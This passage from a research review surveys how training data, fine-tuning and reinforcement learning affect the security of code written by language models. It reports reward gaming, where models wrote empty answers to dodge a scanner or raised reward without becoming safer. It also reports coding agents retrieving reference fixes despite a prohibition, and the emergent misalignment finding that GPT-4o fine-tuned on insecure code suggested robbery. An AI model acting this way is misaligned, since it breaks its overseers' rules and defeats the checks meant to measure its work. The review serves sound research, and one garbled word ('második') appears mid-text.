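Semgrep still reported about 2,800 security findings in the second copy's code, although it had found none in that copy's fine-tuning data. The model had already trained on two trillion tokens before the experiment, so it may have kept coding patterns from that training. Filtering all the training data from the beginning could have a larger effect.

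The researchers also used Semgrep both to select the clean data and to evaluate the results, so the second copy may have learned to avoid only the patterns that Semgrep recognises. They inspected 400 findings and considered 97.75% of them correct, but this check doesn't measure how many flaws Semgrep missed. Some correct findings also matter little for security. In the paper's main example, the first copy used MD5 to create an identifier from a vehicle's listing number, and the second used SHA-256. MD5 is a bad choice for passwords, but nothing in that task suggests that an attacker would gain from breaking the hash.

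Semgrep flagged 5.0% of the first copy's training functions and 5.85% of its output, but the similar totals are partly a coincidence and don't establish that the copy reproduced average care. The kinds of problems were different. Best-practice problems made up more than half of the findings in the training data but only a quarter of those in the output. Many of the output's maintainability problems, such as `if` statements whose two branches do the same thing, were rare in the human code.

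A second study provides much less evidence. Xia and Alalfi (2025), in *Taught by the Flawed*, used Bandit to remove about 6% of 113,811 Python functions, then trained one small model on the full set and another on the filtered one. They tested both models on five requests. On three, neither model wrote code coherent enough to judge, and on a fourth, both wrote secure code.

The two programs differed only in a database lookup. The model trained on all the code joined text into the query, while the model trained on filtered code used question marks as placeholders. But the második model's query repeated the condition on the username over and over, and neither program would run without corrections. Xia and Alalfi call their support for filtering weak.

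### Rewriting code instead of removing it

Removing a careless database query from the training data also removes an example of how to query a database. A developer could keep the example by rewriting the query instead. In *Clean Code, Better Models*, Xue, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had a language model rewrite Python functions to remove "code smells", which are signs of poor design such as a function with too many parameters. After they fine-tuned two models on the rewritten code, the number of smells in the models' output fell by 79.6% and 83.1%.

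That is a large change, but about two thirds of the smells detected in the original collection were names that broke conventions. Learning to name variables consistently is probably easier than learning when a program needs a security check. Rewriting can also introduce mistakes. According to tests on a sample of 50 projects, the rewritten code was correct 91.3% of the time.

*Rewriting Pre-Training Data Boosts LLM Performance in Math and Code* (2025) applies a similar idea to pretraining. It reports better results on programming benchmarks with the same amount of computation, but these benchmarks don't show whether the models also became more careful.

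### Keeping careless code with a label

Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, compared filtering with labels. One of their tests used PEP 8, the official style guide for Python. Labelling worked as follows:

1. **Score each line.** An automatic checker counts violations of the style guide.
2. **Add a marker.** Lines that score above a threshold get a marker for good code, and the others get one for bad code.
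3. **Train on everything.** The model learns to predict the code together with the markers, so it learns which kind of line follows each one.
4. **Ask for good code.** When somebody uses the model, the software supplies the good marker at the start and prevents the model from producing the bad one.

To filter the data, the researchers removed files with a low average score and repeated the remaining files several times, so that both models trained on the same amount of text. The models had 124 million parameters and trained on 3.3 billion tokens, which is tiny by current standards.

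Filtering and labelling both reduced style violations, and filtering reduced them more. But filtering also seemed to do more damage to the model's general ability, which the researchers measured by comparing the model's probabilities with those of a much larger Codex model. By that measure, labelling offered a better compromise between reducing violations and preserving general ability.

On HumanEval, by contrast, labelling did no better than filtering and sometimes did worse. When the models had 100 attempts per problem, filtering was the only method that matched ordinary training. The comparison with Codex may also be unfair to labelled models. Korbak's thesis, *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024), suggests that they look less capable on this kind of measure because text from ordinary models doesn't contain the markers. The researchers inserted good markers between Codex's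 lines to reduce the problem. Overall, the Python results don't clearly favour either method.

Labelling did better on offensive text, reducing the average toxicity score from 0.0141 to 0.0011. It also worked better when the researchers used it throughout pretraining than when they used it for only the last half or tenth. If the same holds for care, developers would do better to label code from the start than to correct careless coding later. But Korbak and colleagues didn't test security, and a style violation is much easier to label than a security flaw because a checker can usually locate the line that contains it.

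### Labelling where text comes from

Developers can also label each training document with its source, so that the model can learn how documents from different sources differ. In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) put each document's web domain in front of its text for the first 90% of training, then used plain text for the last 10%. A model with 1.6 billion parameters trained this way matched the average test score of a model trained without the labels on 50% more data.

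Putting a web address in front of a question could also change the model's answers. The model answered 60.9% of common-sense questions correctly with a trivia site's address, and 53.6% with that of 4chan, a forum known for offensive posts. Even invented addresses could help. This fits the hidden-author view, since an address is evidence of what kind of writer produced the text that follows it.

The effect was usually small, though. Choosing a suitable address for each of ten tests raised the average score by only half a percentage point. Gao and colleagues also didn't test code, so we don't know whether OWASP's address would make a model write more secure programs.

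Developers already use source labels when training larger models. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) describes adding a line to each training document that gives its content type, language, domain and source. These labels identify a document as code and show where it came from, but not how careful its author was. A model could still learn that code from some sources is written more carefully, if the difference is consistent enough.

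Models can also become too dependent on labels. When Gao and colleagues used domains as labels throughout training and then left them out of the test, the score on a set of difficult science questions fell from 42.7% to 28.8%, so they ended training with plain text. *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) found, using artificial languages, that models trained with labels were worse at inferring hidden properties of a text from a short prompt but caught up when the prompt was longer. This could be a serious drawback for code, because many requests are short and come without a label.

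### Deciding what to remove or label

A project, a file or a function may contain both careful and careless code. If a file has nine parameterised queries and one built by joining strings, removing the file loses nine good examples, but keeping it also teaches the model the bad one. Labelling each line avoids this problem, but only when the flaw is in a particular line.

Many security flaws are omissions, as in the Django password check, and every line in the code may be correct. Labelling the whole function would be more accurate than labelling individual lines, but somebody would first have to notice the omission. Scanners are bad at this, so filtering with them would probably help most against flaws such as SQL injection, which many models already avoid fairly often. It would help much less against missing checks.

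Some functions are also secure only because of code elsewhere. A function that builds a query by joining text may be safe if the program calls it only with fixed values. Neither a scanner nor a model in training can detect this from the function alone.

Removing all the flawed code could also make a model worse at recognising flaws, because a security fix or a WebGoat lesson makes little sense without the mistake it addresses. Korbak and colleagues make a similar argument for labels, which let a model learn from undesirable text without imitating it. The concern about recognising flaws is plausible, but the studies of security filtering don't test it. Improta and colleagues looked only at the code their models wrote, and those models had already seen plenty of unfiltered code in pretraining.

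### Does unchanged data explain flat security scores?

In the TechRadar article, the Veracode executive argues that security scores have stagnated because training data has largely stayed the same. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* claims that models trained on public code reproduce its insecurity and therefore share the same weaknesses.

The theory of imitation gives this some support. Nearly all public code is valid. In the collection used by Improta and colleagues, fewer than 1% of functions had syntax errors. A model that gets better at imitating the programmers who wrote this code should therefore write valid code more often, but take precautions only about as often as they do. Veracode's results up to mid-2026 are similar. By then, nearly all the models' code was valid, but their average security score had hardly changed.

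But the data has changed. The executive himself says developers increasingly add synthetic and AI-generated code. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) describes pretraining on public code together with five kinds of material generated from it, including reviews that criticise the code and alternative versions of the same program. Synthetic code could be no more careful than the old code if the models that write it learned from careless programmers. Still, the age of public code isn't enough evidence that nothing has changed.

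The scores haven't all been flat either. GPT-5 models with extended reasoning did much better on Veracode's test than GPT-5-chat. The same public code was available for training all of them, so that code alone can't explain the difference. The executive credits OpenAI's reasoning training and suggests that the company's tuning examples may have included secure code.

Even a flat score could have more than one cause. If post-training rewarded working code and ignored security, models might stay equally careless whether or not the pretraining data improved. Several studies still infer the cause from the models' output. Soltanian Fard Jahromi and colleagues found flaws in code from every model they tested and concluded that models tend to reproduce insecure patterns from their training data. *Investigating The Smells of LLM Generated Code* (2025) reports a strong correlation between code smells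 in human and AI code and suggests that the training data causes them. That may be right, but complicated tasks could also lead both people and models to write complicated code.

Researchers could get better evidence by counting precautions in the training data of successive models, much as suggested earlier for the memory checks in C. If the data explanation is correct, the models should improve on the precautions that have become more common and stay the same on the others, even before post-training.

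Even stronger evidence would come from an experiment in which a developer trains two large models in the same way, except that one learns from more careful code, and tests both with hidden security tests instead of the scanner that selected the data. Improta and colleagues come closest, but they changed only the fine-tuning data of one small model. Repeating pretraining at full scale is very expensive, and *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025) notes that the cost already prevents developers from thoroughly testing their training settings. A frontier developer could at least count the precautions in its own data, but none of the works that blame static data reports such a count for a frontier model.

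## What happens when a model is fine-tuned on careful or careless code?

Repeating pretraining on more careful code is expensive, so most researchers have instead tried to change how already trained models write code. Fine-tuning needs far less data than pretraining. If a few hundred examples make a model take a precaution it used to leave out, the model had probably learned about it before fine-tuning. Fine-tuning on careless code can also show what else a model learns along with the flaws.

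### Learning from repaired code

He and Vechev (2023) introduced an early method called SVEN in *Large Language Models for Code*. SVEN leaves the model unchanged and learns a prefix, a set of numbers that the software loads into the model before the prompt. The prefix acts like an opening instruction, but training can adjust it more finely than a person could adjust a sentence.

The training data consisted of about 1,600 programs from security fixes on GitHub, which the researchers had checked by hand. Where a fix changed the code, training made the repaired version more probable and the vulnerable version less so. Where the code was unchanged, training kept the model's predictions close to the original ones so that the model wouldn't get worse at programming.

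With the prefix, a model with 2.7 billion parameters wrote secure code 92.3% of the time, up from 59.1%, on tasks covering the nine types of flaw in the training data. In one task, a C program had to return an item from a list of three. Without the prefix, the model often checked that the requested position wasn't too high but didn't check whether it was negative. With the prefix, it almost always checked both. The share of HumanEval problems the model solved on the first attempt fell from 14.0% to 11.7% with the prefix.

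In side experiments, the researchers replaced the prefix with the comment "The following code is secure", which had no effect, so describing the code as careful didn't help this model. Temperature made little difference to the security of the original model's code. With the prefix, lower temperatures gave more secure code, as they did after DeepGuard's training, so the safe version had probably become the majority choice.

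*Instruction Tuning for Secure Code Generation* (He, Vero and colleagues, 2024) added security to instruction tuning, the part of post-training in which a model learns from examples to follow requests. Its method, SafeCoder, mixes ordinary examples with pairs of secure and insecure programs. In one pair, the insecure program creates a 1,024-bit encryption key and the secure program creates a 2,048-bit one. The researchers searched 145 million commits for security fixes, used CodeQL to confirm them, and collected 465 good examples. Adding SVEN's data brought the total to 1,268.

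Six small open models wrote secure code on average 59% of the time after pretraining, 65% after ordinary instruction tuning and 91% after tuning with SafeCoder, which adds security examples. Ordinary instruction tuning therefore made these models only slightly more careful, and most of the improvement came from the security examples.

*Secure-Instruct* (2025) replaces the mined fixes with synthetic examples. When used to fine-tune CodeLlama-7B, it matched or beat both SafeCoder and the original model on 29 of 44 types of flaw.

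### Secure programs that don't work

He and Vechev measured security and programming ability on separate sets of tasks, as did He, Vero and colleagues. A model could therefore do well on both sets without writing many programs that worked and were also secure.

*Constrained Decoding for Secure Code Generation* (2024) tested the same programs for both security and whether they worked, using 33 prompts that covered SVEN's nine types of flaw. On 11 of the prompts, SVEN wrote code that was both working and secure less often than the original model did, even though it scored at least as high on the old security measure. In one cross-site scripting task, that measure counted all of SVEN's programs as secure, compared with 22.8% of the original model's. But only 4% of SVEN's programs were both working and secure, compared with 18% of the original model's.

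Dai and colleagues found the same problem on a larger scale when they applied SVEN, SafeCoder and two methods without fine-tuning to two collections of more than 1,000 Python tasks each. The methods often made code more secure but less likely to work, and with many of them the model wrote less code that was both secure and working. The early gains of about 30 percentage points therefore overstate how much these methods would have helped a user.

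### Teaching a model to look for dangers

A newer method, SecPI, is for reasoning models. Wang, Mündler and colleagues (2026), in *SecPI*, wanted such models to consider security without a reminder. Their method has three steps:

1. **Find suitable tasks.** A language model goes through a general collection of programming problems and keeps those where a plausible solution could contain a security flaw. This left 1,327 problems, all in Python and mostly easy.
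2. **Record careful reasoning.** A teacher model, DeepSeek R1, solves each problem with a detailed security prompt. The prompt tells it to list the types of flaw that might arise, draft a working program, and then check and revise the draft.
3. **Remove the prompt.** The researchers fine-tune the target model on the plain problem followed by the teacher's reasoning and solution. The target model never sees the security prompt.

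The target model thus learns to do, without being asked, what the teacher did on request. This is very close to care as defined here. Training a 32-billion-parameter model cost less than $100, including the traces (the written reasoning and solutions).

The researchers tested four open models with ordinary prompts that didn't mention security. The table shows results before and after training:

| Model | CWEval, secure share | CWEval, working and secure | BaxBench, secure share | BaxBench, working and secure |
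|---|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ 32B | 57.5% → 87.5% | 48.2% → 62.2% | 63.6% → 84.2% | 18.4% → 22.0% |
| Qwen 32B-D | 63.4% → 85.2% | 46.9% → 54.1% | 64.8% → 81.7% | 15.7% → 17.3% |
| Qwen 14B-D | 53.7% → 75.4% | 29.6% → 37.1% | 56.9% → 78.9% | 7.3% → 9.3% |
| Llama 70B-D | 60.9% → 79.8% | 40.8% → 49.2% | 52.5% → 86.0% | 8.1% → 10.1% |
| Average gain | 23.1 points | 9.3 points | 23.3 points | 2.3 points |

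On BaxBench's web applications, the share of working programs that were secure rose by 23 points, ten times as much as the share of all programs that both worked and were secure. Dividing the second share by the first gives the share of programs that worked, which averaged only about 20% before training. If the share that worked had stayed the same, the 23-point rise would have added less than five points to the share that both worked and were secure. But the share that worked fell to about 18%, which eliminated roughly half of the possible gain.

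The same calculation for CWEval suggests that working programs fell from about 70% to 61%. Wang, Mündler and colleagues describe the effect on programming ability as slight, but they base this on LiveCodeBench, a set of general programming problems. There, the four models' scores changed by between −7 and +2 points. The cost seems to be higher on the tasks where the models take the extra precautions. SecPI therefore made these models much more careful, but a user would get a smaller benefit, especially on difficult projects. (The BaxBench scores also come from models that had first practised on tasks in the benchmark's format, because the originals produced too few working applications.)

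### What the traces teach

Several variations on the experiment suggest that SecPI mostly teaches a habit. When QwQ trained on its own traces, the share of its code that was secure on CWEval rose by 17.4 points, more than half of the 30-point gain from training on DeepSeek R1's traces. A model can't learn new facts about security from its own writing, so QwQ must already have had much of the knowledge it needed.

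The tasks didn't need to involve security either. Traces for practical programming problems that the filter had rejected raised QwQ's secure share by 25.9 points. But traces for competition puzzles raised it by only 7.5 points and slightly lowered the share of programs that both worked and were secure. The researchers suggest that practical problems still lead the model to search usefully for risks, while puzzles usually contain none and the model may invent them.

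Naming the flaw in the prompt worked best for the untrained model, but traces produced with that prompt were much less effective as training data. When the prompt names the flaw, the teacher model's traces leave out the search for it, so a student model trained on them doesn't learn to search.

Security terms also became more common in QwQ's reasoning after training. At least one general security word appeared in 45.5% of CWEval attempts before training and in all of them afterwards. Coverage of keywords for the relevant flaw rose from 14.5% to 51.8%. The share of secure code was much higher than this coverage both before and after training, so the model evidently takes many precautions without naming the flaw, or describes it in words that weren't on the researchers' list.

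### Do the gains carry over to other flaws?

If fine-tuning makes a model careful in general, it should also help with types of flaw that the training data left out. With SVEN, the secure share of programs rose from 53.4% to 77.1% on four such types, but only from 49.1% to 57.3% on another 13. SafeCoder did worse. For four models tested on new types of flaw, the average secure share rose from 57.9% to 59.5%, but only because Mistral-7B improved by almost ten points, while the average for the other three fell slightly.

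SecPI's gains seem to carry over better to new languages and types of flaw. All its training problems were in Python, but the secure share on CWEval's tasks in other languages rose by 19 to 31 points. The researchers also trained QwQ only on problems involving injection flaws and tested it on memory flaws, then did the reverse. They report large improvements both ways, though some of the numbers must be wrong. For the first test, the paper's table lists 73.3% of programs as working and secure but only 51.3% as secure, and the first figure can't exceed the second. The gain in working and secure programs for that test is also 8.9 points in the table but 9.9 in the abstract. The improvements are probably real, but their size is uncertain.

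The difference between SafeCoder and SecPI may come from what they train on. SafeCoder concentrates on the few fragments that separate a secure program from an insecure one, such as the length of an encryption key. A model can learn to correct those fragments without learning to look for other flaws. A SecPI trace includes the search for flaws, which applies to any kind of flaw. This is only a guess, because the two methods also used different models and tests.

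In another check, Xu and colleagues compared BRACE, their prompting method, with several kinds of fine-tuning on the CyberNative benchmark. Three of the fine-tuning methods used the benchmark's own examples for training. On average, 64.0% of programs were safe with SVEN, 58.0% with GoodVibe (which adjusts only the parts of a model most relevant to security) and 67.8% with LoRA (a general way of fine-tuning that needs little computing power). SafeCoder, which used its original collection of fixes for training, averaged only about 43%, not far above the 34% for a general reminder. Training on examples from the benchmark itself apparently helped a great deal.

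Even those examples didn't help reliably. LoRA averaged 90% in C++ but only about 43% in Java, where a general reminder did slightly better. SVEN's results in C++ ranged from 20% to 92%, depending on the model. BRACE averaged 91.2% without any training, so for these small models, pointing out the danger in each task worked better than training them to be careful.

Some of the best fine-tuning results come from tests that closely resemble the training data. Soltanian Fard Jahromi and colleagues found that fine-tuning worked better than any of their prompts, and they reported an average improvement of about 80%. But the 54 training examples for each language were secure ways of completing the same ten unfinished programs that appeared in the test, so the models could do well by remembering those solutions. Some of the fixes introduced new weaknesses, as also happened with prompting.

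None of these experiments tested precautions outside security, so they don't show whether a model trained with SecPI is more likely to handle an empty file properly or to warn a user before deleting data.

### Fine-tuning on insecure code

In 2025, Betley and colleagues published an experiment in the opposite direction, fine-tuning models on 6,000 requests for Python code, each paired with an answer that contained a vulnerability. The models learned to write insecure code, as intended, but also began to behave badly in conversations unrelated to programming. Betley and colleagues called this emergent misalignment. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), which summarises the experiment, the effect was strongest in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B.

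Two control experiments didn't produce the effect. One trained models on secure code, and the other trained them on insecure code that was requested as teaching material. The flaws in the code therefore can't explain the effect alone, and it must also depend on why the assistant appears to have written them.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues reproduced the main result at OpenAI in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They asked the models 44 questions, such as what the model would do as ruler of the world, and counted an answer as misaligned if it showed malicious intent towards people or promoted illegal or unethical acts. GPT-4o became misaligned after training on insecure answers but not after training on secure answers to the same requests.

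Training on wrong advice about health, law or car maintenance also had this effect, and more strongly than insecure code did. When asked for quick ways to make money, GPT-4o trained on bad car advice suggested a bank robbery and a Ponzi scheme. The researchers suspect that insecure code had a weaker effect partly because models trained on it tended to answer questions with code, which the test didn't count as misaligned.

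To find out what had changed inside GPT-4o, the researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's activations down into many simpler features. Out of 2.1 million features, they picked the 1,000 that had become most active on the test questions after training. They then strengthened each one in the original model to see whether it caused bad behaviour. Strengthening the most influential feature, which they call the "toxic persona", made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it made the misaligned versions behave better. Karvonen's experiment with chess skill used much the same method.

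Training on 200 harmless examples was enough to remove the misalignment caused by training on insecure code. This suggests that the insecure code had mostly changed which character the model adopted, and hadn't destroyed its ability to behave well.

The two follow-up papers seem to explain the effect differently. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* claims in its subtitle that narrow fine-tuning "erodes safety alignment". But Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues tested a version of GPT-4o that had never learned to refuse harmful requests, and it became about as misaligned as the ordinary version. Damage to refusal training therefore can't be the whole explanation.

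### Carelessness or ill intent?

Emergent misalignment fits the general view that models infer a hidden author behind their training data. If a model had learned only a few bad coding patterns, we would not expect it to recommend robbing a bank. However, the effect may not show that models learn carelessness as a trait of that author, so that training on careless code makes them write like a careless person in every context.

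But a careless programmer wouldn't recommend that either. People who forget to parameterise a query don't usually want to harm anyone, so the models seem to have learned something closer to malice. An assistant that repeatedly gives a trusting user vulnerable code without warning looks more like a saboteur than a programmer in a hurry.

The hidden-author formula shows why constant flaws could be evidence of intent. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one author in 1,000 is a saboteur who plants a flaw in every program, and that the rest leave one in half of their programs. After ten flawed programs in a row, the probability that the author is a saboteur has risen from 0.1% to about 51%. If ordinary authors instead make the mistake 85% of the time, roughly as often as people in the password experiments left out hashing, the probability rises to only about 0.5%, because a flaw that nearly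 everybody leaves in is weak evidence of its author's motives. Fine-tuning doesn't literally do this calculation, but the example suggests that ordinary public code, which mixes good and bad habits, should be much less likely to teach malice than 6,000 flawed answers in a row.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues found that when they fine-tuned models on a mix of correct and incorrect answers, misalignment depended on the proportion of incorrect ones. Fine-tuning on natural, human-written data caused broad misalignment only if the fine-tuned model had become slightly incoherent or the original model was already slightly misaligned.

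The teaching control shows that models respond to the apparent reason for a flaw, but not which reason they inferred from the other data. A programmer who writes a vulnerable example for a class is neither careless nor malicious, so the control removes both motives at once. Subtly wrong advice caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong advice, which might suggest that models respond to deception. However, models trained on obviously wrong advice also gave more absurd answers, which the researchers classified as incoherent, and this could account for the difference.

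The tests also checked for malice, not sloppiness. A model that had become careless in other ways, such as omitting a drug's side effects, could have passed them. To find out whether carelessness spreads from code to other kinds of work, researchers would need to fine-tune a model on code that has flaws about as often as ordinary human code, then check whether it leaves out precautions elsewhere.

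## Does reinforcement learning make models more careful?

Pretraining and most fine-tuning use existing examples, but reinforcement learning can reward any answer the model writes, even one that few programmers would write. A rare precaution can therefore become the model's usual choice, but only if the reward depends on it.

### How a reward differs from an example

Many recent studies use an algorithm called GRPO. The model writes a group of answers to the same request, and the algorithm compares each answer's reward with the rest of the group:

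advantage = (reward − group's average reward) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more probable and answers with a negative one less probable.

Suppose a model writes ten programs for the database lookup, and three of them use a parameterised query. If secure programs earn a reward of 1 and the others earn 0, the average is 0.3 and the standard deviation is about 0.46. Each secure program has an advantage of about 1.5, and each insecure one about −0.7. After enough rounds of training, the model could parameterise nearly every query, even if most of the programmers whose code it learned from built queries by joining text.

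If the reward depends only on whether the lookup returns Smith's balance, all ten programs earn 1, so none beats the average and training favours neither kind of query. A security reward also fails to make the model more careful if none of the ten programs is secure, because there is no secure program to reinforce. The model has to take the precaution at least occasionally before training can make it a habit.

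### When people pick the better answer

RLHF rewards the answers that people prefer, so it should make models more careful only if raters notice missing precautions. Raters may often miss them. *Learning Code Preference via Synthetic Evolution* (2024) reports that people did poorly at choosing the more secure of two programs, while most of the language models were nearly perfect. Mistral Large 2 chose correctly in 99.5% of cases. However, some models called up to 47.3% of the pairs equally insecure, although the prompt required them to choose one.

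A preference model might therefore detect flaws that human raters miss. But this test was specifically about security, whereas in ordinary RLHF a preference model learns to predict what people like overall. If the raters overlook a flaw, their ratings don't train the model to penalize it.

Raters also seem to prefer familiar answers. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) cites evidence that people favour answers to which a pretrained model assigns higher probability, even when the alternatives are equally correct. A preference model that predicted their choices perfectly would reproduce this bias. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) cites a similar finding that language models used as judges favour text that is easy for them to predict.

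If most programmers join text directly into their database queries, a pretrained model will usually assign that version a higher probability, and a rater who doesn't notice the danger may prefer it. RLHF could then reinforce the habit. This is an extrapolation, though, because the findings concern answers in general rather than code that lacks precautions.

A direct test would compare the security of a model's code before and after RLHF, but nobody seems to have published one. In the closest evidence, He, Vero and colleagues found that six small models became only slightly more secure after ordinary instruction tuning. They say this is because standard tuning has no mechanism that addresses security. But instruction tuning teaches by example, so the result may not apply to RLHF.

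### Rewards for passing tests

Developers can automatically reward a coding agent when its program passes tests. *AuraForge* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports that existing training collections for coding agents rely mostly on functional tests. One of these collections has about 50,000 tasks.

Careful and careless programs usually both pass functional tests. In SusVibes, the flawed and repaired human versions both pass, so a reward based on those tests would be the same for both. Occasionally a functional test catches a security flaw by accident. For example, a test that looks up a customer called O'Brien can fail if the code is open to SQL injection, because the apostrophe breaks the query. But functional tests can also discourage precautions, because an extra check might reject a legitimate input.

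Strong agents show the pattern we would expect from such training. Wang, Zhao and colleagues found that GPT-5.6 Sol wrote working code for 84.4% of SusVibes tasks, but working and secure code for only 21.5%. On 82 new tasks in JavaScript and TypeScript, the figures were 92.7% and 18.3%. We can't tell the cause from these results, since OpenAI may also have used other rewards.

Wu, Du and colleagues (2026) come closer to isolating the effect of the reward in *Secure Code Generation via Online Reinforcement Learning with Vulnerability Reward Model*. They trained Qwen2.5-Coder 7B to write secure code that stayed similar in length and structure to its original answers. Averaged over two benchmarks, the share of secure programs rose from 47.6% to 54.0%. When they trained the model without the security reward but kept the other rewards, the share rose only to 48.1%.

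This supports the idea that a reward improves only what it measures. But the remaining rewards favoured code that resembled the old code, so it isn't surprising that little changed. A better control, which the published studies of security rewards seem to lack, would reward only test results and measure security before and after training.

### Preferring the repaired program

Preference tuning trains a model on fixed pairs of answers, making the better one more probable relative to the worse one. Xu, Su and colleagues (2024), in *ProSec*, applied it to models that had already been through extensive post-training. They made the pairs from each model's own code:

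1. **Provoke a flaw.** Another language model rewrites an ordinary programming request so that answers are likely to contain a particular type of flaw.
2. **Find the flaw.** The model being trained answers the request several times, and a scanner picks out the vulnerable programs.
3. **Repair it.** The same model receives its vulnerable program with a description of the flaw and writes a corrected version, which the scanner checks.
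4. **Train on the pair.** Training favours the corrected program over the vulnerable one.

ProSec training reduced the share of vulnerable programs on a security benchmark from 50.6% to 33.5% for Phi-3-mini and from 52.0% to 26.0% for CodeLlama 7B, the two main models. The high starting rates show that their earlier post-training hadn't made them very careful. The models could often repair a flaw once they had a description of it, which is further evidence that they had knowledge they didn't use by default.

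Training only on these pairs can make a model add protections everywhere, even where they break the program. Xu, Su and colleagues therefore added pairs in which ordinary code was the better answer to a harmless request. When they kept only a tenth of these extra pairs, just 5.9% of the model's programs were vulnerable, but its general programming score fell from 42.8% before training to 15.3%.

With enough of the extra pairs, general programming scores improved slightly. Later studies disagree about whether ProSec makes code written for security tasks less likely to work. When Wu, Du and colleagues applied ProSec to Qwen2.5-Coder 7B, the model's average functionality score on two security benchmarks fell from 57.3% to 37.2%. But Liu, Diwan and colleagues (2025) applied it to a larger Qwen model in *PurpCode* and found better results on CWEval and no loss on HumanEval. Both groups were comparing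 ProSec with their own methods.

### PurpCode and the empty answer

PurpCode trains a model in two stages. The first teaches it security rules by fine-tuning it on written reasoning that applies them. For a request to load a YAML file, for instance, the reasoning should lead to `yaml.safe_load` rather than `yaml.load`. The second stage is reinforcement learning on about 78,000 security prompts and 46,000 ordinary programming tasks. Amazon's scanner CodeGuru checks the security of the code, and functional tests check whether it works.

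Liu, Diwan and colleagues found that models could exploit a simple security reward by writing no code, since a scanner can't find a flaw in an empty answer. They then gave the full reward only for secure code, and 0.8 for declining to write any. They still rewarded declining because some training requests were malicious.

The results for a model with 14 billion parameters depend greatly on the test:

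| Test | Security check | Before | After learning rules | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CyberSecEval | CodeGuru | 64.9% | 68.2% | 76.6% |
| Prompts from rival teams | CodeGuru | 47.9% | 59.1% | 79.3% |
| CodeLMSec | CodeQL | 39.6% | 54.7% | 98.4% |
| CWEval, Python only | Security tests and CodeQL | 48.0% | 52.0% | 52.0% |

CWEval is the only one of these benchmarks that also requires the code to work. Its percentages appear to come from a set of 25 tasks. If so, the model solved one more task after learning the rules and no further tasks after reinforcement learning. With so few tasks, the benchmark could easily have missed a moderate improvement. The 98.4% on CodeLMSec isn't strong evidence of useful secure code either, because the same model trained with SafeCoder scored 97.9% there and only 20% on CWEval.

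Unlike SafeCoder, PurpCode preserved general programming ability. The model's score rose from 79.9% to 82.4% on an extended version of HumanEval and fell from 68.5% to 66.4% on another programming test. However, when the researchers compared their larger model with commercial ones, they gave every model a prompt containing general safety rules, so those results don't measure how careful the models are without a reminder.

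Wang, Mündler and colleagues, who developed SecPI, later tested the larger PurpCode model on CWEval in several languages. It wrote working and secure code 30.9% of the time. Its secure share was 64.1%, about the same as that of one of their Qwen reasoning models before any security training. PurpCode started from a different, non-reasoning model, so it may still have improved on its starting point.

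### Using a learned checker

Scanners are often slow, and some require code that compiles. The survey *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (2026) also notes that running code often gives no reliable signal about vulnerabilities. Wu, Du and colleagues instead trained a language model with 8 billion parameters to check each program for the flaw that the coding request was likely to lead to.

The researchers had no functional tests for their 24,000 requests, so they rewarded similarity to the original code. They also gave a penalty of 2 to any program that lost more than half its lines, so that an empty answer no longer earned a high reward. Across the three models they trained, the average share of secure programs rose by 5 to 8 percentage points, but a combined score for working and secure code rose by only 2 to 3.5 points. On vulnerability detection benchmarks, about four in ten of the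 programs the checker flagged were secure.

A security reward also needs tasks where the model could write insecure code. *SecureCodeRL* (Sijwali and Saha, 2026) combined functional rewards with a penalty for security problems found by the scanner Bandit, using tasks like those in programming competitions. Bandit found no problems in the paper's small evaluation, so we can't tell whether the penalty had any effect.

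### When the reward rises but security doesn't

*Secure Agentic Coding through Counterexample-Grounded Feedback* (Le, Jang and colleagues, 2026) compared several security rewards on two Qwen coding models. Half of each program's reward came from functional tests and half from a security score. One score came from a static analyser introduced in *Training Language Models to Generate Quality Code with Program Analysis Feedback* (2025), and another from a language model trained to rate security. The paper's own system, FALCON, writes small attack programs, runs them against the code and looks for evidence that an attack succeeded.

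The table shows how often the trained models' code was both working and secure, according to tests that played no part in the training:

| Source of the security score | 3 billion parameters | 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Static analyser | 38.8% | 57.1% |
| Learned rating | 29.5% | 54.5% |
| Static analyser and learned rating | 38.0% | 56.9% |
| FALCON's attacks | 49.3% | 68.7% |
| FALCON with either of the others | 52.0–57.3% | 70.9–77.3% |

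Every model earned more reward as training went on, but the smaller model's results on the separate tests eventually declined when it trained with only the static analyser or only the learned rating. It had apparently learned to write code that earned reward without being safer. The static analyser's makers acknowledge that it relies on approximations and doesn't cover every type of flaw.

The checkers' mistakes help explain this. On CWEval cases with known answers, CodeQL caught only 34% of the insecure ones. GPT-5.2 caught 72% by reading the code, but it also flagged half of the secure cases. FALCON's automatic rules caught 97% and wrongly flagged about 2%. But the researchers supplied the attacks in that comparison, so the 97% measures how well FALCON recognises a successful attack, not how well it finds one.

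FALCON can also miss flaws, because during reinforcement learning it gives a program the full security score unless an attack demonstrably succeeds, even if no attack reached the dangerous code. Le, Jang and colleagues chose this rule because repeatedly penalizing secure programs could make models overly defensive. They also warn that if training keeps reusing the same prepared attacks, a model may learn to resist only those.

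Tests written by people can have similar gaps. Wang, Zhao and colleagues compared maintainers' security tests with tests that a language model had written to check the effects of an attack. The maintainers' tests missed only 1.7% of vulnerable solutions, usually because they tried a single input or route. But they rejected 16.7% of secure ones, mostly for differing from the original fix in some detail. The generated tests missed about as many flaws and rejected only 2.8% of secure solutions. As a reward, the maintainers' tests would partly train a model to imitate the historical fix. (So far, the researchers have used these tests to select examples for fine-tuning and not as rewards.)

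An agent can also pass by finding an existing fix. In 5,174 SusVibes runs where agents had access to the version history and the internet, they retrieved the reference solution 16% of the time, although the prompt prohibited it. If this happened during training, the reward would reinforce looking up the answer.

### Does the habit carry over to other flaws?

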